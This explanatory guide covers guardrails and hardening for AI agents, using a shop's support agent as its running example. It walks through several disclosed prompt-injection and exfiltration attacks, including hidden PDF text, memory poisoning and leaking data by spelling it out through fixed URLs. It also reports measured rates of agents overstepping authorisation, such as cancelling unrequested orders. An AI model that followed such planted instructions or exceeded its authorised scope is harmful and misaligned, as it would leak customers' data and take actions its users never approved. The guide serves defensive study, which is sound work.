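# Guardrails and hardening for deployed AI systems: how to choose, build and test the controls, and what the evidence supports

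## What can go wrong in a deployed AI system, and the three kinds of control

Guardrails are controls that the operator of an AI system puts around a language model to keep it from producing harmful text or taking harmful actions. Hardening is the broader work of removing permissions, connections and data that the system does not need, so that a failure does less damage. Both matter more now that companies connect models to tools. On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a language model that can call tools over several steps: it sends the surrounding software a request, such as to search a database or send an email, reads the result, and picks the next call. While a chatbot's mistake results in bad text, an agent's mistake may transfer money out of an account before anyone notices.

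An online shop might run its support desk with such an agent. The agent reads customers' emails and attachments, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends replies. The shop is the operator, and wrote the agent's standing instructions, such as to refund damaged goods and never discuss another customer's order. The customers are the agent's users, which makes the shop a harder case than most research covers. Papers on agent security usually trust the user and distrust everything else the agent reads. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, draws the trust boundary between the agent and its data, with the user on the trusted side. But anyone with an email address can write to the shop, so it has to treat the emails as untrusted content, along with the attachments and any web page the agent fetches.

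### A jailbreak, an injection and an overeager refund

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its rules forbid. At the shop, a customer wraps his request in a long role-play until the agent answers, under the shop's name, with racist abuse or a recipe for a poison. The customer causes this deliberately. The answer embarrasses the shop, and a working poison recipe could also harm strangers.

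In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that the AI system reads. Suppose a fraudster complains to a shop about a broken lamp and attaches a PDF containing a line of white text on a white page, which tells the shop's agent to look up a certain customer's last order and put her home address in the reply. A member of staff who opens the file sees only a photo of a lamp. The agent also receives the white text, and if it complies, the shop has given a customer's address to a stranger. The sender need not be the person who planted the text, since an honest customer could unknowingly forward a seller's invoice with the same line hidden in it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) calls harmful words from a chatbot a content failure and harmful actions by an agent an authorisation failure, and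 the leaked address roughly fits the second category.

Sources differ on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, classes it as one. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", keeps the two separate in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), because developers who merge them tend to dismiss injection. They don't much mind if a model embarrasses its vendor by giving out a napalm recipe. Willison's usage suits the shop better. An email in which a customer openly claims that a manager has approved a double refund is still hard to classify, because it is both a user's request and a planted instruction. The shop should treat it as an injection, since the customer wants the shop's money rather than forbidden text.

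An overeager action is a harmful step that an agent takes in good faith towards the user's goal, but beyond what the user authorised. It doesn't require an attacker. Suppose a customer writes that her lamp arrived broken and asks the shop to sort it out. The agent refunds the lamp, then cancels two chairs that were still on their way to her. The agent's wrong guess about the scope of the request causes the harm, and the vague email and the agent's broad permissions contribute to it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar real case, in which a user told a coding agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster and tried to delete it.

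*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents go beyond what they were authorised to do, using about 7,500 trials over 500 scenarios, all with harmless requests. It counts an action as overeager if the prompt doesn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and the action either changes something or reads from a place the researchers had listed as sensitive, such as a folder of access keys. Three products with permissive settings overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, while OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product it ran in. In a paired comparison, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what was allowed, but did so in 17.1% of scenarios when the researchers removed those lines.

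These rates are useful for comparing products, but they are a poor guide to a normal working day because the researchers included only scenarios with traps for a careless agent. The same applies to the 19.51% in *SNARE* (2026), which assembles scenarios to elicit the behaviour. Neither study tested a working support desk. Still, the spread in rates for a single model suggests that the shop can fix much of the problem by changing the software around the model.

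Anthropic lists two further causes of dangerous actions. An agent may make an honest error, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy, or a misaligned model may pursue a goal of its own. The shop can block a wrong refund without knowing what caused it.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Before the model replies, the software joins all the input into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The shop's instructions come first, followed by the email, the text of the PDF and the order record. Markers between the parts label them as instructions, user message or tool result, and developers train models to give the operator's part more weight. But the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as processing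 the whole context as one text despite the markers, so untrusted passages can imitate trusted ones.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, to find out which role the model attributes to a passage. It found that across four model architectures, the models assigned roles by writing style, and the tags did not reliably separate them. A model may therefore attribute a line in a PDF to the shop's management because it sounds like them. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that prompt injection cannot be completely prevented in models that map instructions and data into the same vector space with no enforced separation. Even if the proof is correct, it does not establish how rare successful attacks can become, which a shop would want to know.

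Security engineers have met this confusion before, and the most famous case had a cure. Suppose the shop's website finds orders by pasting whatever a visitor types into a database query written in SQL:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '[visitor's text]'`

In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` into a shop's email field. This closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every order in the shop. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes `WHERE email = ?`, and the database works out the structure of the query before inserting the visitor's text, so the text can only be a value. The database looks for a customer whose email address is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds none, without anyone having to recognise the attack. Narisetty and colleagues see the same pattern in other old flaws, such as buffer overflows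 and cross-site scripting, which engineers contained by fixing the structure, while attempts to detect bad input failed.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against expecting prompt injection to be fixed the way SQL injection was. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, says that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a mitigation can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token. Software can use SQL's grammar and parser to set the instructions before it adds any data, but natural language gives it no way to separate the instructions from the text of an email. "Please refund the order" is the same sentence whether the shop's manager or a fraudster wrote it. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt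 injection as completely as SQL injection.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text, while David C calls the comparison dangerous. Their views are largely compatible, because the flaws do share a cause and the danger is in assuming that the same fix works for both. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists proposed fixes for prompt injection, such as typed regions of the context and data blocks that cannot act as instructions, and notes that the hard part is giving such labels a real effect.

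David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. If the confusion is permanent, the operator can only reduce the chance of an attack and the damage it does, and the remaining risk is too high for some systems. For the shop, this means assuming that some malicious email will get through and asking what the agent could do next.

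### Filters, architectural controls and organisational controls

A guardrail classifier, or filter, is a model or rule set that labels inputs, outputs or actions as acceptable or not. The shop could use one to check every email and attachment before the agent reads it, and hold back anything that looks like planted instructions. A filter can block acceptable items or let unacceptable ones through.

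An architectural control is a limit that ordinary software enforces outside the model, whatever anyone has persuaded the model to attempt. The shop's refund function can enforce such limits. It accepts an order number and an amount, refuses any amount above the order's total, and sends the money to the card used for the order. It has no field for another card number, so the model cannot use it to send a refund to a different card, whatever instructions an email contains.

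Organisational controls are practices of the people who run the system, such as staged release, log review or incident response. At the shop, a staff member reviews each day's refunds and failed tool calls and is authorised to switch off the refund tool. David C expects attackers to need several tries to hone an attack, so early failed calls may reveal them.

These controls are not equally effective against the three failures. The refund function can't stop a racist reply, because the harm is in the words. Of these controls, only a filter on outgoing mail can act in time. The refund function also can't stop the white text in the PDF, which asks for an address. The shop needs a second limit for that, which lets the system open only the orders of the customer who wrote in. A filter for injections misses the cancelled chairs because the customer's email was innocent, and both limits miss them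 because nobody wrote a rule about cancellations. Architectural controls like these limits are reliable, but they cover only what someone thought to restrict. The daily review will find the cancellation, but a day late.

David C advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do, rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. This advice is based on how models work, and it needs testing. Some defences fall outside the three families. Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions, or mark untrusted text in the prompt. Like filters, both make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out, and an organisation that uses another company's model has to accept the training it comes with. Researchers also classify defences in different ways. Ma and colleagues divide them into prompt-level, filter-based and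 system-level defences, and most of their system-level group are architectural controls.

### Four measures and a benchmark

Suppose the shop checks its agent before launch. It runs 180 harmless emails and 20 with planted instructions through the filter, then tests the complete system on 50 attacked tasks and 40 legitimate ones.

| Measure | What it counts | The shop's test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
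| False positive rate | Harmless items that the filter blocks | 9 of 180 emails | 5% |
| Miss rate (false negative rate) | Harmful items that the filter lets through | 3 of 20 emails | 15% |
| Attack success rate | Attacked tasks in which the attacker reaches his goal | 6 of 50 tasks | 12% |
| Utility | Legitimate tasks that the system still completes with the defence in place | 34 of 40 tasks | 85% |

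Unlike the miss rate, which measures only the filter, the attack success rate measures the whole system. An attack email that gets past the filter may still fail because the model ignores it or the refund function rejects the request. Utility has to be compared with a baseline. If the agent completed 36 of the 40 tasks without the filter and 34 with it, the filter reduced utility by two tasks. Measuring utility also shows when a filter achieves a low miss rate by blocking legitimate mail. A filter that blocks all mail has a miss rate of zero, but it also prevents the shop from answering customers' emails.

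An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of attempts or of tasks. If testers make ten attempts at each of 50 tasks and 60 of the 500 succeed, the rate per attempt is 12%. If those 60 successes are spread over 25 tasks, the rate per task is 50%. The gap can be large in practice. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 (since superseded) in coding environments, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

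Much of the published evidence on agents comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It contains 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It pairs these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases, and places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in an incoming email. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated accounts to decide whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded.

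The number of cases varies between papers; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations. Papers may also report utility both with and without an attack.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Debenedetti and colleagues designed the AgentDojo benchmark so that others could add new attacks, and they warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any one attack. Most evaluations have nevertheless used the handwritten attack texts that come with the benchmark. One of these tells the agent that it must carry out the attacker's task before the user's. A filter can do very well on such texts by detecting their phrasing rather than what makes an instruction malicious.

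An adaptive attacker knows the defence, or learns about it by trial, and adjusts the attack to get past it. The shop's fraudster sends a planted refund request, waits to see whether money arrives, then rewords it and sends it again from another address. He does not need to see inside the system. Ma and colleagues gave their automated attacker only a signal when an attack succeeded, which was enough to raise its success rate against one purpose-built filter from zero to 28.0%.

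A fixed set of attacks measures resistance to attacks that existed before the test. It takes little effort to run, is repeatable, and lets the shop compare two versions of its system. A defence that fails it is likely to fail in use, because real attackers have those texts too. An adaptive test measures resistance to someone who is actively trying to beat the defence. Its result depends on how hard that person tries, so a weak attacker's failure is little evidence that the defence works. In an experiment by Narisetty and colleagues, an adaptive attack failed to beat an architectural control. They had tried only one handwritten attack template on one small model, so they describe the result as consistent with the control being a harder target, but don't claim to have established it.

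## Mapping what a compromised system could do

How much a 12% attack success rate matters depends on what a successful attack could do. The shop might accept that rate if the agent could only recite the returns policy, but it can't accept it for an agent that can send out home addresses. Before choosing any control, the shop should assume that an attacker has taken over the agent and map what he could make it do. The shop can do this without any attack texts, but it needs an accurate account of which systems are connected to each other.

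### Inputs, tools and outward channels

The shop starts by listing every input and everyone who can write to it. Emails, attachments and web pages are the obvious entries. The order record is easy to miss because it sits in the shop's own database, but it contains a delivery note typed by the customer. A fraudster could order a cheap lamp, put an instruction in that note and wait for the agent to look up the order. The security company Radware warns in *ZombieAgent* that anything ChatGPT can read through a connector (a link to an outside service such as Gmail or GitHub) can carry an attacker's instructions.

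Attackers can exploit inputs other than text, such as clicks. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, waits for a click before it runs any of nine built-in tasks. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that the assistant never checked whether the click was real. Any other extension in the browser could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security*. If the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, this happened silently.

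Next, the shop lists the worst use of every tool. The order lookup is for checking purchases, but at worst it reads any customer's address. The refund function pays only the card used for the order, but the fraudster may own that card and falsely claim that a lamp was broken. The tool that fetches web pages can leak private data even though it only reads. To fetch a page, the software sends the site the page's full address, and an attacker can have the agent add private data to that address. Websites commonly log requested addresses, as *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) explains, so the site's owner can read the data there.

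Fetching a page therefore also belongs on the list of outward channels, which should include every way that information can leave. Replies to customers are on it, and so are images, because the program that displays a message may request them from someone else's server without a click. Chat apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch previews of links, and the security company PromptArmor points out that a preview makes the same kind of request as a click. A shared record, such as a returns form that the shop shares with its courier, is a channel if an outsider can read it. In a warning quoted by The Hacker News, Praetorian counts any field, log, database entry or file that the model can write to. PromptArmor describes a case in which an application blocked a malicious reply before the user saw it, but the data leaked through the provider's logs.

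Then the shop traces the paths from untrusted text to a leak or a harmful action. The model reads everything in a conversation as one sequence, so the shop should assume that any untrusted text there can trigger any available tool. With four inputs and five tools, the shop doesn't have to check twenty separate pairs, only which tools and data the agent has while untrusted text is present. The shop also has to trace text that the agent saves. If the agent writes a note on a customer's account and reads it next week, an instruction in the note could influence the agent again.

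### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two rules help to find dangerous combinations of capabilities quickly. The older is the "lethal trifecta", which Simon Willison described in June 2025 as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three. If any one is missing, the attacker has no private data to steal, no way to give the agent instructions, or no way to receive the data.

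Willison lists 17 reports of such attacks since April 2023, on products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities, usually by closing the outward channel. He worries more about people who combine tools from different makers, because no vendor can close a channel that a user opens by adding another company's tool. The shop's agent is in this position because someone assembled it from a mail system, an order database and a web tool, and it has the whole trifecta.

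The trifecta covers only the theft of data, a gap that Willison acknowledges in *Prompt injection* (2025). A false refund costs the shop money without any secret leaving the building. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published that October, fills this gap by widening the last property. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties within a session:

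- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as an order or a bank balance. A person or some other reliable check must supervise any agent that needs all three properties at once. Meta modelled the rule on one from Chromium, Google's open-source browser project. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes the original 2019 rule, which lets programmers combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

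Meta works through an email assistant much like the shop's. The designer can drop A by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, drop B by keeping it away from real data, or drop C by letting it write only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The shop can't drop A, because its agent has to answer strangers, or B, because the agent couldn't find the order without it. The shop therefore has to drop C by having a person approve refunds and replies, or else give the agent a much narrower version of B. Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration midway. For example, it could browse the web without private data, then permanently lose outside communication and gain access to internal systems. This wouldn't satisfy the rule at the shop, because the agent has to send a reply at the end.

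The Rule of Two has gaps as well. Meta's diagram originally marked every pair of properties as "safe", and Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm without any private data. Suppose the shop has a second agent that reads customers' questions and updates the public help page. It has no access to private data, but a fraudster could use it to replace the shop's phone number with his own. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can act only on systems that don't matter for security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend mostly on deciding which systems are sensitive, and few people would think to include a help page.

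The phrase "within a session" also offers less protection than it seems to, because an agent's memory can carry an attacker's instructions into later sessions. Meta treats a session with a fresh context window as a new start. Radware got around this by sharing a file that wrote instructions into ChatGPT's memory, which the model consults in later chats. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each question, even in a new conversation. If an agent has a memory, the shop should count that memory as an input to every later session.

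Neither rule would have stopped the agent from mistakenly cancelling the two chairs, because that failure can happen without hostile text. Meta says its rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. This is a good reason to keep the list of worst uses even for an agent that passes these rules.

### The shop's paths

The shop's map might look like this before it adds any controls beyond the limits in the refund function.

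| Path | Harm | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Email or attachment → order lookup → reply | A stranger learns a customer's address | No |
| Email or attachment → order lookup → request to a web page | The same leak, with nothing odd in the sent mail | No |
| False complaint → refund | The shop pays for goods that arrived intact | Sometimes, if it can recover the money |
| Hostile or merely vague email → cancellation | A customer's chairs don't arrive | Yes, if someone notices in time |
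| Email → note on an account → later conversation | A planted instruction takes effect days later | It can delete the note, but not recall what has leaked since |
| Email → reply | Abuse or a false promise goes out under the shop's name | No, though it can apologise |

Attack paths that look similar can differ in whether the harm can be undone. A wrong refund and a leaked address may each begin with one email. The shop can cap the refund at the price of a lamp and ask for the money back, but it can't undo the leak once a stranger has seen the address. The leak is worse if the agent can call the order lookup repeatedly, because one email could then expose many customers.

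### Four disclosed cases

Published attacks can be used to test whether such a map would have helped. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct an attack that Aim Security found on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses an employee's mail and files to answer questions. Radware found ZombieAgent in ChatGPT, and Miggo Security found a flaw in Google's assistant Gemini, which The Hacker News covered. Both became public in January 2026. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a later attack, also from 2026, on the assistant built into Atlassian's task tracker Jira and its document system Confluence.

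| Case | Untrusted input | Private data | Outward channel | Control in place | What closed the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An outsider's email | The employee's mail and files | An image that the chat window loaded by itself | An injection classifier, link removal and a list of permitted domains | Microsoft's server-side fix, May 2025 |
| ZombieAgent | An email or a shared file | Mail, connected drives, chat history and memories | Web addresses that ChatGPT opened from OpenAI's servers | A ban on altering web addresses | OpenAI's fix, December 16, 2025 |
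| Gemini calendar flaw | The description in a meeting invitation | The user's private meetings | A new calendar event that the attacker could often see | Google Calendar's privacy controls | A fix after disclosure, with no public detail in The Hacker News |
| Rovo | An uploaded file, or text such as a support ticket | Jira tickets and Confluence documents | A tool that opens web addresses | A switch that disabled web search | Nothing by the time PromptArmor published |

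Data could leave Copilot through the chat window, because the window loaded images. A designer working from Copilot's list of tools might have missed this channel, since Copilot could not send email on its own. The attack still had to get past several controls. The classifier missed the instructions because the attacker had worded them as an ordinary business request to a human reader. The software that removed links recognised one way of writing them but not another. The browser would load images only from permitted domains, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses at anyone's request.

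A good map would have included the images. The Teams relay is harder to foresee because doing so requires detailed knowledge of what each permitted service does. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft later began stripping such links and images from incoming content. They add that it reportedly introduced options to stop Copilot from using messages from outside senders in certain contexts, though Copilot may then ignore some relevant information. They call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production system, but Willison's list of similar reports begins two years earlier.

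The ZombieAgent attack bypassed OpenAI's patch for an earlier attack called ShadowLeak. In ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's research agent attach inbox data to an attacker's web address. OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open addresses only exactly as it had received them. Radware's Zvika Babo then supplied a set of fixed addresses, each standing for one character, and had ChatGPT spell out the data by opening them in order. The patch stopped ChatGPT from adding data to an address, but ChatGPT could still leak data through its choice of which addresses to open.

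The memory attack also got past a control that stopped a chat from using memory after it had used connectors. The control did not stop a chat from reading memory first and then using connectors, so someone tracing paths has to check both orders.

OpenAI then went further and restricted ChatGPT to opening a link from an email only if the link appears in a public index or the user supplied it, according to Particle News' *Radware's ZombieAgent bypasses ChatGPT fixes, forcing new OpenAI restrictions*. OpenAI builds the index with a crawler that has no access to users' conversations, so a link in it is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. For any other link, ChatGPT has to look elsewhere or warn the user.

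Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls this a significant but incomplete improvement. A large website probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for an attacker to assign one to each letter and digit and have the agent spell out data by visiting them. The post suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make long messages harder to send, but short ones, such as whether a customer has ever complained, would still get through.

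The Gemini attack used no web address, so every control on links would have missed it. A user asked about his schedule, and Gemini read the attacker's invitation along with the real meetings. It then summarised the private meetings in a new event, which the attacker could see in many company calendars. The calendar's privacy settings didn't help, because Gemini was acting with the user's own access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may allow access to a system, but it doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised. The shop's shared returns form is the same kind of channel as the calendar.

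When an administrator turned off web search for a whole company in Atlassian's Rovo, the agent kept the tool that opens search results, though the administrator could reasonably believe it had lost access to the web. PromptArmor used that tool to send out tickets and documents without any approval step. The shop should therefore take its list from the tools that the software actually offers the model, not from a settings page. PromptArmor notes that Rovo also displays images from outside servers, so removing the page-opening tool alone might not be enough. PromptArmor reported the flaws to Atlassian on May 23, and Rovo was still vulnerable after more than two months and several follow-ups.

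### What attackers have actually taken

All four cases are researchers' demonstrations, and the evidence of real losses is thin. Microsoft reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that ShadowLeak wasn't evidence of a public campaign against victims. It also gives two severity scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both rate what the flaw would have allowed rather than actual damage. Radware and PromptArmor sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in alarming findings, though Radware says staff at Bugcrowd, the platform where it reported the flaw, reproduced its attack.

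The lack of known victims is only weak reassurance, because these attacks leave few traces where a victim would look. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might never appear in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring. In the Rovo attack, a user who reopened the chat saw normal suggestions for his tickets. The email used in EchoLeak contained an instruction telling Copilot not to mention the email.

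Willison (2026), in *security*, covers a more worrying example from software development: "Clinejection", the compromise of production releases of the coding tool Cline through prompts to an AI system that sorted incoming issue reports. Strangers can write to an issue tracker, and a release reaches everyone who installs it, so on a map this path would connect about the least trusted input to about the most consequential action. None of these sources reports how much money or how many records were lost, so the shop can't calculate an expected loss from them, but it can use them to check its own map for channels it has overlooked.

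### Paths to remove and paths to watch

Once the shop has mapped the paths, it can check whether its support desk would still work without each one. If the agent rarely needs the web, the shop can remove the fetching tool, which eliminates the second leak in its table. If the agent does need the web, a network allowlist is a less drastic restriction. The shop can also remove cancellations from the agent's tools and leave them to staff, so that a fraudster can't get the agent to cancel an order and the agent can't cancel one on a guess. It can limit account notes to a fixed menu of options, such as "damaged in transit", so that nobody can plant text there for the agent to read the following week.

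The order lookup has to stay, but limiting it to the sender's own orders removes the path to other people's addresses, provided the shop verifies who the sender is. An email's sender address is easy to forge, so the software should require a stronger check, such as a login, before it opens an order. Designs that prevent untrusted text from influencing decisions can remove more paths.

Two of the paths, writing replies and issuing refunds, are part of the agent's job. The shop can only filter the replies or have staff approve the risky ones. The refund function already limits the amount and the card, but it cannot check whether the lamp was broken. A dishonest customer could fool a human clerk with the same story, so the shop will have to set a refund limit it can afford and watch for customers who repeatedly report broken lamps.

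## Setting up a guardrail classifier

The shop can stop its agent from cancelling orders, but the agent still has to read and answer strangers' emails, and permissions can't separate a polite reply from an abusive one. The shop needs a filter for that. The shop has to decide what the filter checks, what kind of filter to use, how suspicious an item must look to raise an alarm, and what happens after an alarm. Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a filter that wrongly flags only one harmless email in 200 may produce mostly false alarms.

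### What the filter checks

| Material to check | What a filter could catch at the shop | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's message | A role-play that leads up to a poison recipe | Instructions hidden in the attachment |
| Retrieved content, such as attachments, order notes and web pages | The white text in the PDF | Instructions worded as ordinary business |
| The agent's draft reply | Racist abuse | A wrong refund |
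| The whole exchange | A forbidden request spread over several emails | An address leaked through a web request |
| A proposed action, such as a tool call | The cancellation of two chairs that nobody mentioned | A refund for a lamp that was never broken |

Some coding agents, such as Claude Code, already check proposed actions this way.

The same filter can perform very differently at different stages of a system's operation. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested filters on robots. Llama Guard, Meta's open filter for harmful text, wrongly flagged 2.68% of safe tasks at the perception stage, before the robot had made a plan, and 18.39% at the planning stage. Giving the filters the robot's camera image as well lowered their false positive rates, but it also made the warning signs less prominent and let attacks through.

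Filters on replies need a different measure from filters on requests. For a reply filter, the shop should count the harmful replies that reach a customer. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran six kinds of known jailbreak against the model Llama-3-8B. Without a filter, 9.98% of attempts succeeded. Llama Guard reduced this to 9.20% when it checked the requests and to 8.79% when it checked the replies. The reply filter let 98.30% of the attempts through, but the model had already refused most of them, and a refusal is safe to send. Llama Guard made little difference in either position, though Zhang and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own method.

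Some filters can't accept everything an agent reads. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared filters for attacks on language models. He had to leave Llama Guard and Meta's smaller Prompt Guard 2 out of his test on attacks planted in tool results because neither could represent the descriptions of an agent's tools. He also had to feed Prompt Guard 2 long texts in chunks of 512 tokens and keep the highest score, which makes false alarms more likely on long documents. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, a harmless attachment of 20 chunks has a 9.5% chance of raising an alarm (1 − 0.995²⁰). The shop should measure its false positive rate per email, including all attachments and checks.

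### Rules, trained classifiers, prompted models and probes

A rule is a fixed test, such as a pattern that finds card numbers in outgoing mail. Rules are fast and anyone can inspect them, but they are easy to evade. The attack on Copilot, for example, used a link format that the link remover didn't recognise. Rules can still help by preparing text for another filter. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find and decode Base64, a way of writing any data as letters and digits, because its classifier would otherwise classify an encoded attack as harmless.

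A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. In Reflex-Guard, a model with 33 million parameters converts each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. A simple classifier then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The logistic regression version converts the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Other trained filters are themselves language models. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters and labels text "safe" or "unsafe". Similar open models include Google's ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Aegis. Companies can also rent a filter, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, Azure Content Safety or Lakera Guard. Ahmed and colleagues object that cloud services add network delay and require the operator to send users' text to a third party, which matters to a shop whose emails contain home addresses.

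A developer can also write the rules in ordinary language and have a language model apply them. OpenAI released two open models for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* says the smaller model is faster because it uses only 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters at a time. It also says the licence lets anyone modify and deploy both models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them where harms change quickly, where the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, where developers lack training examples, or where a well-explained label matters more than speed. The shop could use one to find replies that promise a refund outside its returns policy, since no ready-made filter would be written for that policy. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* added ready-written policies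 for protecting teenagers. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says a dedicated trained classifier may perform better for more complex risks.

The wording of the prompt strongly affects what the classifier flags. Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B with four prompts for detecting injections planted in emails and other content, and the model's detection rate ranged from 11% to 93%. The 93% came from a prompt telling the model to act as a security analyst, but with that prompt the model also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

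A probe classifies a text from the main model's activations, the numbers that each of the model's layers computes for every token. Fomin applied logistic regression to the 4,096 activations of Llama-3.1-8B's last layer at the end of the user's message. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) puts the saving at a factor of about a million compared with a separate language model. It also found that probes detect attacks better if the developer appends a short text asking the model to classify the message and reads the activations at the end of that text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's paper on probes for its own model, cites studies in which probes often found dangerous interactions earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read text.

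A company that uses another company's closed model has no access to its activations. Fomin mentions that it could run a small open model alongside the closed one and probe the open model instead.

None of these types is best on every measure. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested dedicated filters and general-purpose language models on the same items. The general-purpose models wrongly flagged 32.9% of harmless items on average and missed 18.2% of harmful ones. Among the dedicated filters, ShieldGemma wrongly flagged 3.8% and missed 50.2%, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.8% and missed 34.5%, and WildGuard wrongly flagged 13.1% and missed 10.9%. Much of the difference may come from where each developer drew the line between safe and unsafe, and an operator can often move that line.

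### Setting the threshold

Most trained classifiers and probes give each item a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the filter flags it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless items. A prompted model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has no such setting, so its operator has to reword the prompt instead, and the effect is hard to predict.

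The shop should first decide what false positive rate it can accept. It could then take 10,000 ordinary emails from its archive, checked to exclude real attacks, and run them through the filter. For a false positive rate of 0.5%, it would set the threshold just below the 50th-highest score. It would then run a separate collection of attacks through the filter at that threshold and count the misses for each type of attack. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own filter, sets the threshold in a similar way, using held-out data to keep false positives at or below 1%.

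Counting misses by attack type matters because different types can receive very different scores. At their default threshold of 0.25, Ahmed and colleagues caught every encoded prompt and every attack that adds a string of machine-generated characters. They had to lower the threshold to 0.03 for DrAttack, which breaks a harmful request into pieces and puts them in a harmless template.

It takes a lot of data to establish that a false positive rate is very low. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a rate of 0.42%, which is one harmless item wrongly flagged out of 238. A filter with a true rate of 1% could easily produce a result that good. To show with 95% confidence that its filter's rate is below 0.05%, the shop would need to test about 6,000 harmless emails without a false positive.

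The threshold can also come from a formula, which Kumar and Sahaym (2026) use in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, a study of filters for retrieved documents. Let *p* be the probability that an item is an attack, and suppose missing an attack is ρ times as bad as blocking a harmless item. The expected harm is then ρ*p* if the item is let through and 1 − *p* if it is blocked, so blocking is better when *p* is above 1/(1 + ρ). If the shop thinks a leaked address is 20 times as bad as a delayed email, it should hold everything with a probability above 1/21, or 4.8%.

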